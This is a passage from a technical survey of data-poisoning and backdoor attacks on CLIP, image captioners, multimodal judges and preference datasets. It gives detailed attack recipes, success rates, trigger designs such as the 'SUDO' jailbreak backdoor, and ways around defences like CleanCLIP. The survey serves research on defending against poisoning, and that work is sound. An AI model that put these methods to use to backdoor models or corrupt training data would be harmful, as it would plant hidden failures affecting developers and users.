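Nightshade came out in January 2024, more than a year after LAION stopped collecting links, so Re-LAION-5B can include a Nightshade picture only if an artist put it at an address already on the list. This would be split-view poisoning by the original owner, who would not need to buy a domain, so the search for changed ownership would have missed it. A hash check would catch it. For a list compiled today, however, the hash would be taken from the altered picture, so the check would not catch it.

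Ordinary image processing may weaken the effect of poisoned pictures. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* tells artists to resize their pictures before applying the program for best results. By default, img2dataset resizes every picture to 256 by 256 pixels and saves it as a JPEG. Nightshade targets image generators, so its changes might not mislead a captioner or a judge.

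Developers can also look for the changes. LightShed, a program from researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere, detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and could remove the alterations. A later test in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) found that LightShed flagged 93.8% of Nightshade pictures but only half of those altered with Glaze. One of Nightshade's developers told The Markup's *Meet Nightshade a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023) that artists also benefit if companies filter out their pictures, since they didn't want them used for training. A malicious poisoner would gain nothing from that, and has good reason to avoid a public tool. LightShed learned from publicly available examples, which a developer would not have for an attacker's private method.

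## Poisoned captions and backdoors in CLIP

Someone who runs their own web page can put a false caption under any picture, whereas the buyer of an expired domain controls only the pictures. CLIP learns from pairs of pictures and captions, so false captions can make it associate a picture with the wrong text. SPA-VL used CLIP to find images and CLIP-DPO used it to rank answers, so a poisoned CLIP could introduce errors into datasets like theirs.

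### The contrastive loss

CLIP trains on batches of N pairs. Let uᵢ be the embedding of the i-th image and vᵢ the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length 1, so that uᵢ · vₖ is the cosine similarity of image i and caption k. The model converts an image's similarities to all N captions into probabilities:

pᵢₖ = exp(uᵢ · vₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ · vⱼ / τ)

The temperature τ is a small positive number that the model learns. If τ is 0.01, a caption whose similarity to the image is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times the probability. Let qᵢ be the probability in the other direction, that caption i belongs to image i and not to another image in the batch. The contrastive loss is

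L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ (log pᵢᵢ + log qᵢ)

Leaving aside the fixed length of the vectors, the image-to-caption half of this loss moves the embedding of image i in the direction

(1/τ) × [(1 − pᵢᵢ)vᵢ − Σₖ≠ᵢ pᵢₖvₖ]

Training moves an image towards its own caption with weight 1 − pᵢᵢ, where pᵢᵢ is the probability the model gives that caption, and away from the others. If the model gives a dog photograph's true caption a probability of 0.99, the weight is 0.01, whereas a false caption of "banana" with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 0.99. A false pair like this therefore has about a hundred times the weight of a true pair that the model has already learned.

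*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) points out, however, that thousands of dog photographs with dog captions all change the model in the same direction, while a poisoned pair gets little reinforcement from the rest of the data. The similarity between its image and caption therefore rises more slowly early in training.

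In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) identified another difficulty for the attacker. The model can also reduce the loss by moving the caption's embedding towards the picture's, which leaves the picture's embedding where it was. Their solution was to give the same picture many different captions about the target, so that moving the one picture's embedding is easier than moving every caption's.

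### Three images in three million

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on two datasets of captioned web images: Conceptual Captions (CC3M), with about 3 million pairs, and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC. To cause a targeted error, they randomly picked a photograph and one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard image classification test. They then found training captions containing the class name, such as "basketball", and attached them to copies of the photograph.

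To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a text for each class, such as "a photo of a basketball", and picks the closest. With three poisoned pairs in Conceptual Captions, the model put the target photograph in the attacker's chosen class 40% of the time. With 15 in the YFCC subset, the same proportion of the data, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. This attack needs no trigger, but the attacker has to know in advance the exact image to target.

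To create a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis put a 16-by-16-pixel patch on many different 224-by-224-pixel photographs and gave them captions about the target class. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of Conceptual Captions, the attack succeeded 50% of the time. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy on ordinary images, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor. However, the patch did affect the embeddings. Two random photographs typically had a similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.78 when both had the patch.

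The number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share of the data. In a further experiment, 300 poisoned pairs worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. Seventy-five were enough until the dataset reached about a million pairs, then became less effective. Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger, while one with 30 million always did. Many current encoders are much larger, so their size is unlikely to protect them.

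Later tests suggest that even fewer examples are needed. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) got a 95% success rate with 75 poisoned pairs in 3 million, and 98% with 300. Part of the difference may be because they made 64 passes through the data, compared with 30 for Carlini and Terzis, and always used "banana" as the target.

### Attacks since 2021

Backdoor attacks can also work without false captions, which is called clean-label poisoning. Bansal and colleagues also put a patch on 1,500 images whose captions already mentioned bananas. The trained model then labelled 84% of other images with the patch as bananas. This method would suit the buyer of an expired domain.

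The attacks above use an arbitrary pattern as the patch. *BadCLIP* (2024) describes a patch that the attacker computes from the weights of the victim's starting model. The attacker adjusts the patch until that model already places images containing it close to descriptions and photographs of bananas, and far from other images, so training on the poisoned pairs has to change the model only slightly. The experiment started with OpenAI's released CLIP and continued training it on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned. The attack succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 96.3% for an arbitrary patch. The computed patch has a larger advantage in that the backdoor it creates is harder to remove.

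*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) developed this attack further. Its patch resembles a QR code, and a phrase about the target is inserted into the original caption instead of replacing it. With the same number of poisoned pairs, the success rate was 99.99%. It fell to 65% in a physical test, where printing errors, camera angles and obstructions interfere with the pattern. None of the other attacks tested there exceeded 18%.

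A backdoor can also arise by accident. Huang and colleagues found an apparently unintentional one in the original CC3M data and in a popular model released by OpenCLIP, a project that publishes open versions of CLIP.

### What a backdoored CLIP would do in a pipeline

To use a backdoored CLIP against a preference dataset, an attacker must get the poison into the CLIP model that the pipeline will use, and later get images with the trigger into the pipeline. Nobody can now poison OpenAI's original CLIP by posting images, because its weights have been public and fixed since 2021. A pipeline with a newer CLIP trained on web data is more exposed, as is a developer who downloads an altered copy of the original. Bansal and colleagues made such a copy, which had a 94.6% attack success rate and lost only about one point of ordinary accuracy.

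If the pipeline searches for images, as SPA-VL's did, the trigger could move an irrelevant picture up the results for the target word. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) tested the reverse search, from images to captions. With a small patch of coloured stripes on the image, the target was among the top five captions 99.9% of the time. A search from text to images uses the same similarity scores, but the altered pictures would have to outrank the many genuine pictures of the target. A backdoor mainly saves effort compared with adjusting each picture's pixels to match a keyword, since the same patch can be used on every picture.

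If a backdoored CLIP model were used to filter image-text pairs, as CLIP was for LAION, it would tend to accept a false caption about the target on any image with the trigger, and might reject the true one. Training the next CLIP model on the accepted pairs could then give it the same backdoor. No one has demonstrated this cycle. The nearest evidence is that a safety filter Carlini and colleagues built on a poisoned CLIP model blocked harmless pictures.

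CLIP can also serve as the image encoder of a VLM, including one that writes captions or judges answers. If the encoder represents every picture with the trigger as a banana, the language model has little other information about the picture. But the rest of the VLM learns to interpret the encoder's output during its own training, which may weaken the effect. The closest test is a linear probe, in which researchers freeze the encoder and train a simple classifier on its outputs for clean images. In Liang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary patch attack succeeded 97% of the time when CLIP classified images by comparing them with texts, but only 0.2% of the time through a linear probe. The computed patches succeeded much more often through the probe, at 76% for BadCLIP and 87% for BadCLIP++.

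These results show that some backdoors survive a change of task, but they don't give a success rate for VLMs. A VLM's projector and language model are more complicated than a linear probe, and many VLMs use a grid of vectors from inside the encoder instead of the single embedding that CLIP compares with text.

### How a trigger could swap two answers

Take an invented example of CLIP-DPO's ranking, in which the description with the higher CLIP score wins. It has a photograph of apples, two descriptions and a CLIP model in which a striped patch means "banana":

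| Description | Score without the patch | Score with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| "A bowl of red apples on a table" | 33 | 32 |
| "A bowl of bananas on a table" | 29 | 36 |

Without the patch, the true description scores 4 points higher than the false one. The patch raises the false description's score by 7 points and lowers the true one's by 1, so the false description now scores 4 points higher. It becomes the chosen answer, and the true description becomes the rejected one. Both scores are above CLIP-DPO's minimum of about 28, and their difference is above the minimum of about 2, so the pair stays in the dataset.

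In general, if g is the true description's lead without the trigger, and the trigger changes the true and false scores by Δₜ and Δ_f, the order reverses when

Δ_f − Δₜ > g

The reversed pair also passes CLIP-DPO's minimum difference only if the left side exceeds g + 2. It does here, since the left side is 8 and g + 2 is 6.

DPO would then train the VLM to prefer "bananas" for this image. If many images with the patch produced the same reversal, the VLM might learn to associate the patch with bananas. It would have acquired the backdoor from the model that scored its data, even if its own encoder was clean.

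The attack studies above measured classification, linear probes and retrieval, but none tested this path. Apparently no published experiment has used a backdoored CLIP to rank answers and then trained a VLM on the resulting pairs. The size of the shift in the example is plausible. In one of Bansal and colleagues' poisoned models, the average similarity between an image and the same image with a trigger was only about 0.2, compared with 0.8 in a clean model. A shift that large could easily change a text score by several points.

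The harder part for the attacker is getting a suitable false description. If both candidates describe apples and the trigger moves the image towards bananas, both scores will probably fall. The pair may then fall below the minimum score and be excluded from the dataset. A small VLM is most likely to write "bananas" if it has the same backdoored encoder as the scorer, because the trigger could then both cause the false description and give it a high score. Using unrelated models to write and score the descriptions would make this less likely, but CLIP encoders are so common that a developer would have to check whether the two models share one.

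### Repairing a poisoned model

Further training on clean pairs does almost nothing by itself to remove a backdoor from CLIP. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, a patch attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time after further training with the contrastive loss. Clean pairs don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it.

Their method, CleanCLIP, adds a second loss that treats images and texts separately. It makes a distorted copy of each image and pulls the two embeddings together, while pushing the embeddings of different images apart. It does the same for texts, using copies with some words replaced, moved or deleted. The image encoder then has to represent what an image contains without its caption, which weakens the link between the trigger and the word "banana". With 100,000 clean pairs, the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 10.5%,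 and ordinary accuracy fell from 19.1% to 18.1%. On the altered copy of OpenAI's model, CleanCLIP reduced the success rate from 94.6% to 17%.

The method depends on having enough clean data. With 10,000 clean pairs, the patch attack still succeeded 53% of the time. The method also has to be applied after the model has trained on the poisoned data. When Bansal and colleagues used the same combination of losses to train a model on poisoned data from the start, the attack succeeded 91% of the time.

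Singh and colleagues found a simple way around CleanCLIP that requires no knowledge of the victim's model. When they replaced the random noise in the usual patch with coloured stripes, CleanCLIP reduced the attack's success rate only from 99.8% to 62.3%. With the word "Watermarked" written across the image as the trigger, 42.4% of attacks still worked. Singh and colleagues suggest that CleanCLIP's distortions resemble random noise but not stripes or letters. Adding stripes to the distortions removed one striped trigger, but the word trigger still worked, and a defender doesn't know which pattern to add. In a pipeline like SPA-VL's, the filter for visible text might catch the word, but probably not the stripes.

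Their alternative, PAR, pushes the model's embeddings away from those of the poisoned model, up to a set distance, while the contrastive loss on clean pairs preserves its accuracy. PAR reduced the striped patch's success rate to 42.4% and the written word's to 18.1%. On a different encoder, half of the striped-patch attacks still succeeded after PAR. Using 500,000 synthetic pairs instead of real ones reduced that rate to 3.7%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from about 60% to 48%.

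### Training that resists poison

Other methods try to stop the model from learning the backdoor. RoCLIP, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps a changing pool of random captions. In every third pass through the data, it matches each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. A dog photograph with a banana caption will usually get a dog caption, or at least not one about bananas, as long as the model hasn't yet learned the false association. RoCLIP also distorts the images and captions during training.

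On a million pairs, RoCLIP reduced targeted errors from 93.75% to 12.5% and a backdoor's success rate from 78% to zero. Distortion accounted for much of the protection. In a smaller test, distortion without the pool cut the backdoor's success rate from 42.3% to 0.3%.

The same team's next method, SafeCLIP, is designed to keep suspicious pairs out of the contrastive loss. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) describes training on images and texts separately for five passes, then making one pass with the contrastive loss at a very low learning rate. After this, true pairs tend to have higher image-text similarities than poisoned ones. SafeCLIP fits two overlapping bell curves to the similarities and treats a pair as safe if it has more than a 90% probability of belonging to the higher curve. Only safe pairs go into the contrastive loss, while the model continues to train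 on the other pairs' images and texts separately. The safe set then grows by one percentage point after each pass.

In a test on a million pairs, the first safe set contained 11% of the data, and its share of poisoned pairs was less than a hundredth of the original 0.05%. SafeCLIP reduced the rate of targeted errors from 93.75% to zero and the success rate of backdoors from as high as 100% to between zero and 5%, depending on the dataset. Its average accuracy was about the same as ordinary CLIP's. In the same comparison, RoCLIP lowered accuracy by nearly ten points, although the team had set it to use the caption pool more often than in the earlier paper's main test.

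Liang and colleagues later tested all three defences against newer attacks. The first three rows below give the attack success rate, and the last gives the ordinary accuracy of an unpoisoned model after the same treatment, all in percent.

| Attack | No defence | CleanCLIP | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 97.00 | 17.13 | 91.06 | 0.11 |
| BadCLIP | 98.81 | 89.60 | 90.13 | 0.12 |
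| BadCLIP++ | 99.99 | 99.98 | 97.05 | 0.37 |
| None (accuracy) | 59.69 | 55.44 | 58.32 | 20.94 |

RoCLIP's poor result against an ordinary patch conflicts with Yang and colleagues' finding. This is probably because Yang and colleagues trained new models, whereas Liang and colleagues started from OpenAI's already trained CLIP, which had strong associations between images and words.

SafeCLIP stopped every attack in the table, but Liang and colleagues consider it impractical because it reduces accuracy. This may be too harsh. SafeCLIP is a method for training a model from scratch, and Yang and colleagues' models, trained on only 3 million pairs, scored 18% to 19% on ImageNet with or without it. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from losing the benefit of OpenAI's 400 million pairs. Nobody seems to have published a test of SafeCLIP at that scale, so its effect on a useful model's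 accuracy is unknown.

The BadCLIP++ figures are also for an attacker with more power than an image publisher has. The full attack adds two terms to the victim's training loss to make the backdoor harder to remove, and only someone who controls the training can add them. Without these terms, 81% of attacks still succeeded after CleanCLIP. That result is closer to what altered data alone could achieve, although the attacker would still need to compute the patch from a similar model and choose which training images to poison.

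Developers who use CLIP as a finished component may be unable to apply any of these methods. According to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), VLMs and search systems typically use a frozen CLIP encoder, and the people defending these systems often have neither the encoder's weights nor a set of images known to be clean. CleanCLIP and PAR need the weights and clean pairs, and RoCLIP and SafeCLIP need control over the original training.

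## Images altered to mislead automatic captioners and judges

An attacker doesn't need a backdoored captioner if they can make an ordinary one describe a picture wrongly. They alter the pixels slightly and post the picture, and the pipeline generates the false caption. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) traces such pictures from the captioner to the image generators trained on the captions.

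Image generators now depend heavily on captioners. Wu and colleagues looked up how the makers of 13 generators had prepared their training data. All who disclosed this had used captions from a VLM since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in August 2023. Only OpenAI and Google used private VLMs, so an attacker could download the captioner behind any of the others.

### Captioners that named the wrong subject

Suppose an attacker wants a generator to produce statues when a user asks for a cat. The attacker alters photographs of statues until the captioner's image encoder represents them much as it would photographs of cats. The model that writes the caption receives only the encoder's output, so it describes a cat. No colour value changes by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and a person still sees a statue. Shafahi and colleagues' altered image of a dog worked in a similar way, except that its label was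 correct.

Wu and colleagues counted a success only if the caption named the false subject, left out the real one, and was closer to a picture of the false subject, as measured by CLIP. The table gives success rates in percent. The first two columns show results on two collections of pictures for an attacker who knows the captioner's weights.

| Captioner | LAION Aesthetics | Photo-Concept-Bucket | Weights not used |
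|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73 | 89 | 73 |
| BLIP-3 | 71 | 93 | 81 |
| CogVLM | 72 | 91 | 19 |
| Google Vertex AI | – | – | 45 |
| Microsoft Azure AI | – | – | 42 |

Pictures altered to fool one captioner fooled other captioners less than 1% of the time. For the last column, the team altered each picture to mislead eight public CLIP-type encoders at once. LLaVA's result in that column is less impressive than it looks because its encoder is one of OpenAI's CLIP models, which were among the eight. CogVLM's encoder differs more from the eight, which probably explains its low figure.

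The paper's abstract reports a success rate of over 73% against the commercial services, which is how often generators failed after training on pictures that had already fooled those services. The services wrote the false caption less than half the time, but they charge only $0.60 to $1.50 per 1,000 captions, so an attacker can test pictures and post the ones that work. Microsoft told the team that the findings had no security impact.

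Wu and colleagues belong to the Chicago group behind Nightshade. Nightshade images keep their correct captions and do harm through their altered pixels. In 2025 the group planned to release Hemlock, a mislabelling tool for artists. If artists adopt it, images that mislead captioners could become common even if no one targets a particular dataset.

### How many images the generators needed

The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator, on 12,500 captioned pictures and attacked 25 subjects at once. They then prompted the model for each subject and used CLIP to check whether the generated image showed it. The model failed 9% of the time with no poison, 58% with 25 poisoned pictures per subject, 82% with 50 and 95% with 125. Two larger generators, SDXL and FLUX, failed 94% and 99% of the time with 125 per subject.

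These numbers per subject are small, but 125 pictures for each of 25 subjects make up a quarter of the training data. The team also trained one older model from scratch on about 500,000 pictures, with 500 poisoned ones per subject, or 2.5% in total. That model failed 97% of the time. A failure is any picture that CLIP doesn't classify as the requested subject, so a generally damaged generator would also have a high failure rate. However, Wu and colleagues report that the outputs often showed the subject the attacker had chosen.

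All the poisoned pictures in these tests had already fooled the captioner. If an attacker couldn't test pictures first and only 45% of them fooled the captioner, the attacker would need to place about 280 to get 125 false captions.

False captions seem to cause most of the failures. When the team gave unaltered pictures the same kind of false caption by hand, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed 85% of the time, compared with 95% for the altered pictures. For the two larger generators, the difference was one percentage point.

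### How close this comes to preference data

This is the closest published parallel to poisoning preference data through web images. The attacker controls only the pixels, and a model in the pipeline writes the false text, which nobody checks. Duan and colleagues classify attacks through captioners as an indirect, upstream route, separate from poisoning the preference data itself.

The parallel is nearly exact for datasets that have a model write the prompt and always prefer a real photograph to a generated image. If the model captions the photograph falsely, that caption becomes the prompt, and a photograph of the wrong subject becomes the preferred output.

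Altering images to mislead captioners is a weaker attack on a VLM's preference pairs than on the captions used to train Wu and colleagues' generators. Those generators learned the link between word and picture in every false caption, whereas DPO learns from the difference between two answers. If both answers call a statue a cat, the error largely cancels out. To teach the error, the attacker needs a pair in which only one answer contains it and the judge prefers that answer. An image that fools every model in the pipeline could therefore be less useful to the attacker than one that fools only the judge and some of the models that write answers.

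An attacker would also find it harder to get enough altered pictures into SPA-VL. The dataset took about a hundred pictures for each keyword, so even 25 per subject would be a quarter of them. The weights of Gemini, which captioned the pictures, are not public, and the models that wrote the answers received the pictures directly.

Altered images can change answers as well as captions, and some developers use them to make preference data. *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) describes altering images so that a VLM relies on its language model's assumptions instead of the picture, which produces worse answers to train against. An attacker could do more with a captioner that already has a backdoor. In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), a barely visible trigger encodes whatever caption the attacker wants the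 captioner to write.

### Raising a judge's score

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, tested models that score how well a picture matches a prompt. They took 750 pictures from DALL-E 3 and changed each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. One LLaVA-based judge is asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, and its score is the probability of "yes" times 100. The changes raised its average score from 63.0 to 98.6.

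That was the largest rise among the tests of picture quality. When the same model wrote out a rating, the average rose by only 0.7 to 4 points, depending on the instructions, from starting scores of 84 to 89. A judge based on Qwen2.5-VL, another open VLM, was easier to mislead in this format, and its ratings rose by 11 to 13 points. In a separate test on harmful pictures, one of its average safety ratings rose from 28 to 83.

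### Two answers or two images

These judges scored one picture at a time, but a preference pair compares two answers about the same image. An alteration that raises both answers' scores equally does not change which one wins. To make the false answer win, the alteration has to favour it by more than the true answer's lead, as in the earlier example of apples and bananas.

When a judge compares two images, the attacker only has to raise their own image's score above the other's, which doesn't change. An image that trails by 10 points wins if its score rises by 13.

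A general rise in scores could still spoil a comparison between answers. Scores have a ceiling, so answers that deserved 60 and 80 might both end up near 98, leaving a tie or an arbitrary choice. SPA-VL dropped ties, so a tie would have removed the pair from the training data rather than adding a false preference.

The rise that Wang, Pang and colleagues found was not entirely general, though, because they tailored each alteration to a text. The text was the picture's own prompt in the quality test and an unrelated, harmless scene in the safety test. An attacker who used the text of a false answer might give that answer an advantage over a true one. Wu and colleagues' captions also suggest this, since the successful ones named the false subject and left out the real one. Neither team measured how far the scores of true and false answers moved apart.

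Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Phi*, came closer to this case by asking a VLM to choose between two answers to a question about a picture. With an unaltered city scene, LLaVA-1.5 chose the answer critical of the city 18.5% of the time. With an altered version, it did so 74.1% of the time, on questions the team had not used to make the alteration. For Llama 3.2, the figure rose from 1.9% to 100%.

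A small change to one image can therefore push a model towards one of two answers. However, Lan and colleagues had access to the models' weights, and they asked the models to respond rather than to judge which answer was better. The answers about the city also differed in attitude, and a judge may be harder to mislead when one answer is plainly false.

*Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that visible edits, such as writing the prompt across the picture, can mislead a model comparing images. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, compared two sets of generated pictures in five subject areas. In four of them, the first set won no more often than the second before the team edited it, but won more often afterwards.

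### What swapping the order can catch

The reversals occurred even though Hwang and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Swapping the order should help against a cruder attack that dictates the judge's words. In *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures to make four open VLMs write a text chosen in advance, and succeeded in 78% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and the question. If such a picture always made a judge write "the first answer is better", the judge would favour the other answer after a swap, and a pipeline like SPA-VL's, which ran GPT-4V's comparisons in both orders, would drop the pair.

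Hwang and colleagues found that telling the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, to disregard superficial changes only slightly reduced the gain from adding a black border, from 10.4% to 10.1%. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the gain to 7.4%.

### Cleaning the image first

Wu and colleagues found that compressing pictures as JPEGs before captioning them blocked all the false captions. The attack still succeeded 11% of the time after blurring and 26% after adding random noise. When the attacker allowed for JPEG compression in advance, the success rates were 89% with compression, 42% with blurring and 63% with noise. The pictures made to mislead eight encoders still worked after compression 77% of the time without this preparation.

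Judges showed a similar pattern. A Qwen-based judge gave unaltered pictures a score of 75.4 and altered ones 89.0, but random cropping lowered the score for altered pictures to 79.9. When Wang, Pang and colleagues designed the alteration to withstand such processing, the score after cropping was 87.8.

A stronger method, DiffPure, uses an image generator to remove the alterations. In Wu and colleagues' test, it cut the success rate of the prepared attack to 1.7%. It also removed real detail and made the captions so much worse that an ordinary quality filter would have discarded over a quarter of the dataset. Cleaning 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on one graphics card. Wu and colleagues consider this unattractive at scale, but preference datasets are much smaller than the collections used to train generators. At the same speed, SPA-VL's 31,894 training images would take about 17 days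 on one card, or less than a day on 20, so the loss of detail is a more serious drawback than the processing time.

### Checking with other models

A second model can check whether a caption fits its picture. Wu and colleagues used CLIP to remove the worst-matching pairs, with a threshold that also removed 5% of clean ones. The filter caught every picture from the basic attack. When the attacker also raised the CLIP score of the false caption, the filter caught only 6%, and it caught 13% of the pictures made for eight encoders. The attacker who raised the score knew exactly which checker the developer used. A private checker unrelated to CLIP might do better, but the team didn't test one.

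Using several captioners helps only if the pipeline chooses well among their captions. Nvidia trained its SANA generator on captions from several VLMs, with CLIP scores influencing which caption was used. Wu and colleagues reproduced this setup with three captioners. When the caption with the highest CLIP score always won, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, because the attacker had raised that score. When the choice was more random, the attack succeeded 38% of the time, close to the one third expected if the images fooled only one of the three captioners.

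Requiring the captioners to agree would probably have stopped many of those pictures, though Wu and colleagues did not try it. The effect would depend on whether the rule required a majority or unanimity. If LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM had all received the same pictures made to mislead eight encoders, at least 54% of the pictures would have fooled both LLaVA and BLIP-3 (73 + 81 − 100), enough to win a majority vote, but no more than 19% could have fooled all three.

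Judges need to be unrelated for the same reason. Wang, Pang and colleagues altered pictures using a small Qwen model, and a larger Qwen model's yes-or-no score rose from 79.2 to 90.6. The same attack raised GPT-5's average ratings by less than one point, which they present as evidence that commercial judges are vulnerable too. But such a small rise would rarely decide which item in a pair is preferred. Attacking several encoders at once might work better, as it did against Google's and Microsoft's captioners.

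Research on text-only reward models gives some indirect support for using disagreement as a warning. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that finds misleading answers by looking for disagreement between two reward models. The method exposed different weaknesses in each of the three leading models tested. A pipeline could discard pairs on which its judges disagree, or send them to human reviewers. Discarding them would also remove some sound pairs, probably including many of the difficult ones most useful for training.

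## How many corrupted preference pairs it takes

False preferences can enter a dataset when an altered image misleads the judge or when someone swaps the preferred and rejected answers. Most measurements of how many false preferences it takes to change a model come from text-only language models. Published figures for attacks with a trigger range from about 0.5% to 5% of the training pairs, but the studies differ too much to tell from these figures which training method is safer.

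### A trigger word in human feedback

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, attacked training that uses a separate reward model. They took about 42,500 comparisons in which people had picked the less harmful of two answers. In some, they added the word "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected answers, so that the model would behave safely unless a request contained that word.

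The reward model was easy to corrupt. Trained on clean preference pairs, a version built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the training pairs, or about 212, lowered its accuracy on prompts with the trigger to 42.5%, and poisoning 5% lowered it to 28.2%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

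Passing the backdoor on to the language model required more poisoned pairs. Rando and Tramèr trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter models against the poisoned reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. An unpoisoned reward model then scored the trained models' answers to 224 test prompts. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the pairs, or 2,100, were poisoned. During PPO the language model writes its own answers, so the attacker controls only the prompts, and only if the developer reuses them from the reward model's training data. Poisoning 3% was enough when PPO ran for two passes instead of one, or when all the poisoned prompts were about murder. The murder backdoor worked poorly on other topics, however.

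### Half a percent against DPO

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used the same data and the same kind of trigger, but trained with DPO. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough, compared with at least 4% for PPO, a figure they took from Rando and Tramèr. They tested three models of about 7 billion parameters each.

The low figure depends on which pairs the attacker swaps. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a clean model on the whole dataset, then chose the pairs that this model ordered correctly by the widest margins. The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the poisoned Llama 2 model's answers after five passes through the data.

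| Share poisoned | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning a random 0.5% of pairs had no more effect than poisoning 0.1%, and matching the effect of a chosen 0.5% took a random 4%. Much of the apparent gap between DPO and PPO therefore comes from how the pairs were chosen. The number of training passes also matters, since after two passes the chosen 0.5% scored 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random pairs. DPO may still be more sensitive than PPO to how the pairs are chosen, because Rando and Tramèr got no consistent benefit from choosing the pairs that differed most in harmfulness.

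To choose pairs this way, an attacker needs the finished dataset and a model much like the victim's. The best pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma, although Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%. Someone who can only put images online has neither the dataset nor control over the labels.

Whether the attack uses a trigger also makes a large difference. Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to swap a selected 25% of the pairs to get the same effect as swapping 50% at random.

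### Promoting a brand or a politician

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, favourably or unfavourably without a trigger. They added 3,500 pairs to 349,000 comparisons from Reddit (1%) and 2,000 to another set of 44,000 (4.6%). In most of the added pairs, the chosen answer contained the name with the desired sentiment.

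The reward model, which had about 3 billion parameters, then scored such answers above the originally preferred ones about 90% of the time on the Reddit data and 88% on the smaller set. A clean reward model already did so 65% of the time on the Reddit data, compared with 22% on the smaller set, so poisoning raised the rate much less on the Reddit data.

The team generated 32 answers to each prompt and trained the final model, which has about 11 billion parameters, on the answer with the highest reward. One round of this training roughly doubled the frequency of the desired mentions in most experiments. The poisoned answers were also in the data for the model's earlier supervised training. Using separate data for the reward model and the final model weakened the attack.

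*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar attack to 22 models trained with DPO, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers poisoned 3% of the pairs, using as the trigger "What do you think?", a sentence an innocent user might easily type. They measured success by the increase in the percentage of answers that mentioned the chosen name. Averaged over four names, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B.

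Larger models were not reliably safer. The attack added an average of 66.9 points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 12.0 in the 13-billion-parameter version, but 8.0 in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model and 54.0 in the largest. The effect also depended on the name used. In the smaller Llama 2, the attack added 95.9 points for "Trump" but only 4.3 for "Tesla".

| Study | Training | Poisoned share | Measure of success |
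|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model, then PPO | 5% | Harmfulness with the trigger, scored by a clean reward model |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | 0.5%, chosen | Harmfulness with the trigger, rated by GPT-4 and a clean reward model |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Reward model, then training on the best of 32 answers | 1% and 4.6% | Frequency of a name with the desired sentiment |
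| Fu and colleagues | DPO | 3% | Increase in mentions of a name with the trigger |

The percentages can't be read as a common threshold because the attacks had different goals, such as making a model mention a brand or making it answer any harmful request. Fu and colleagues also found that the same 3% had almost no effect on one model and a very large effect on another.

### Why a contradictory pair keeps its force

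The DPO formula helps explain how a few false pairs can matter among many true ones. With β = 0.1, the weight βσ(−βm) is 0.012 for a true pair that the model already orders correctly by a margin of m = 20. Swapping the answers in that pair raises the weight to 0.088.

These two weights add up to β, because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. Swapping the answers removes a pull of 0.012 in the right direction and adds one of 0.088 in the wrong direction, a total change of 0.1. The total is the same at any margin, so a false label does not become harmless once the model has learned the right answer.

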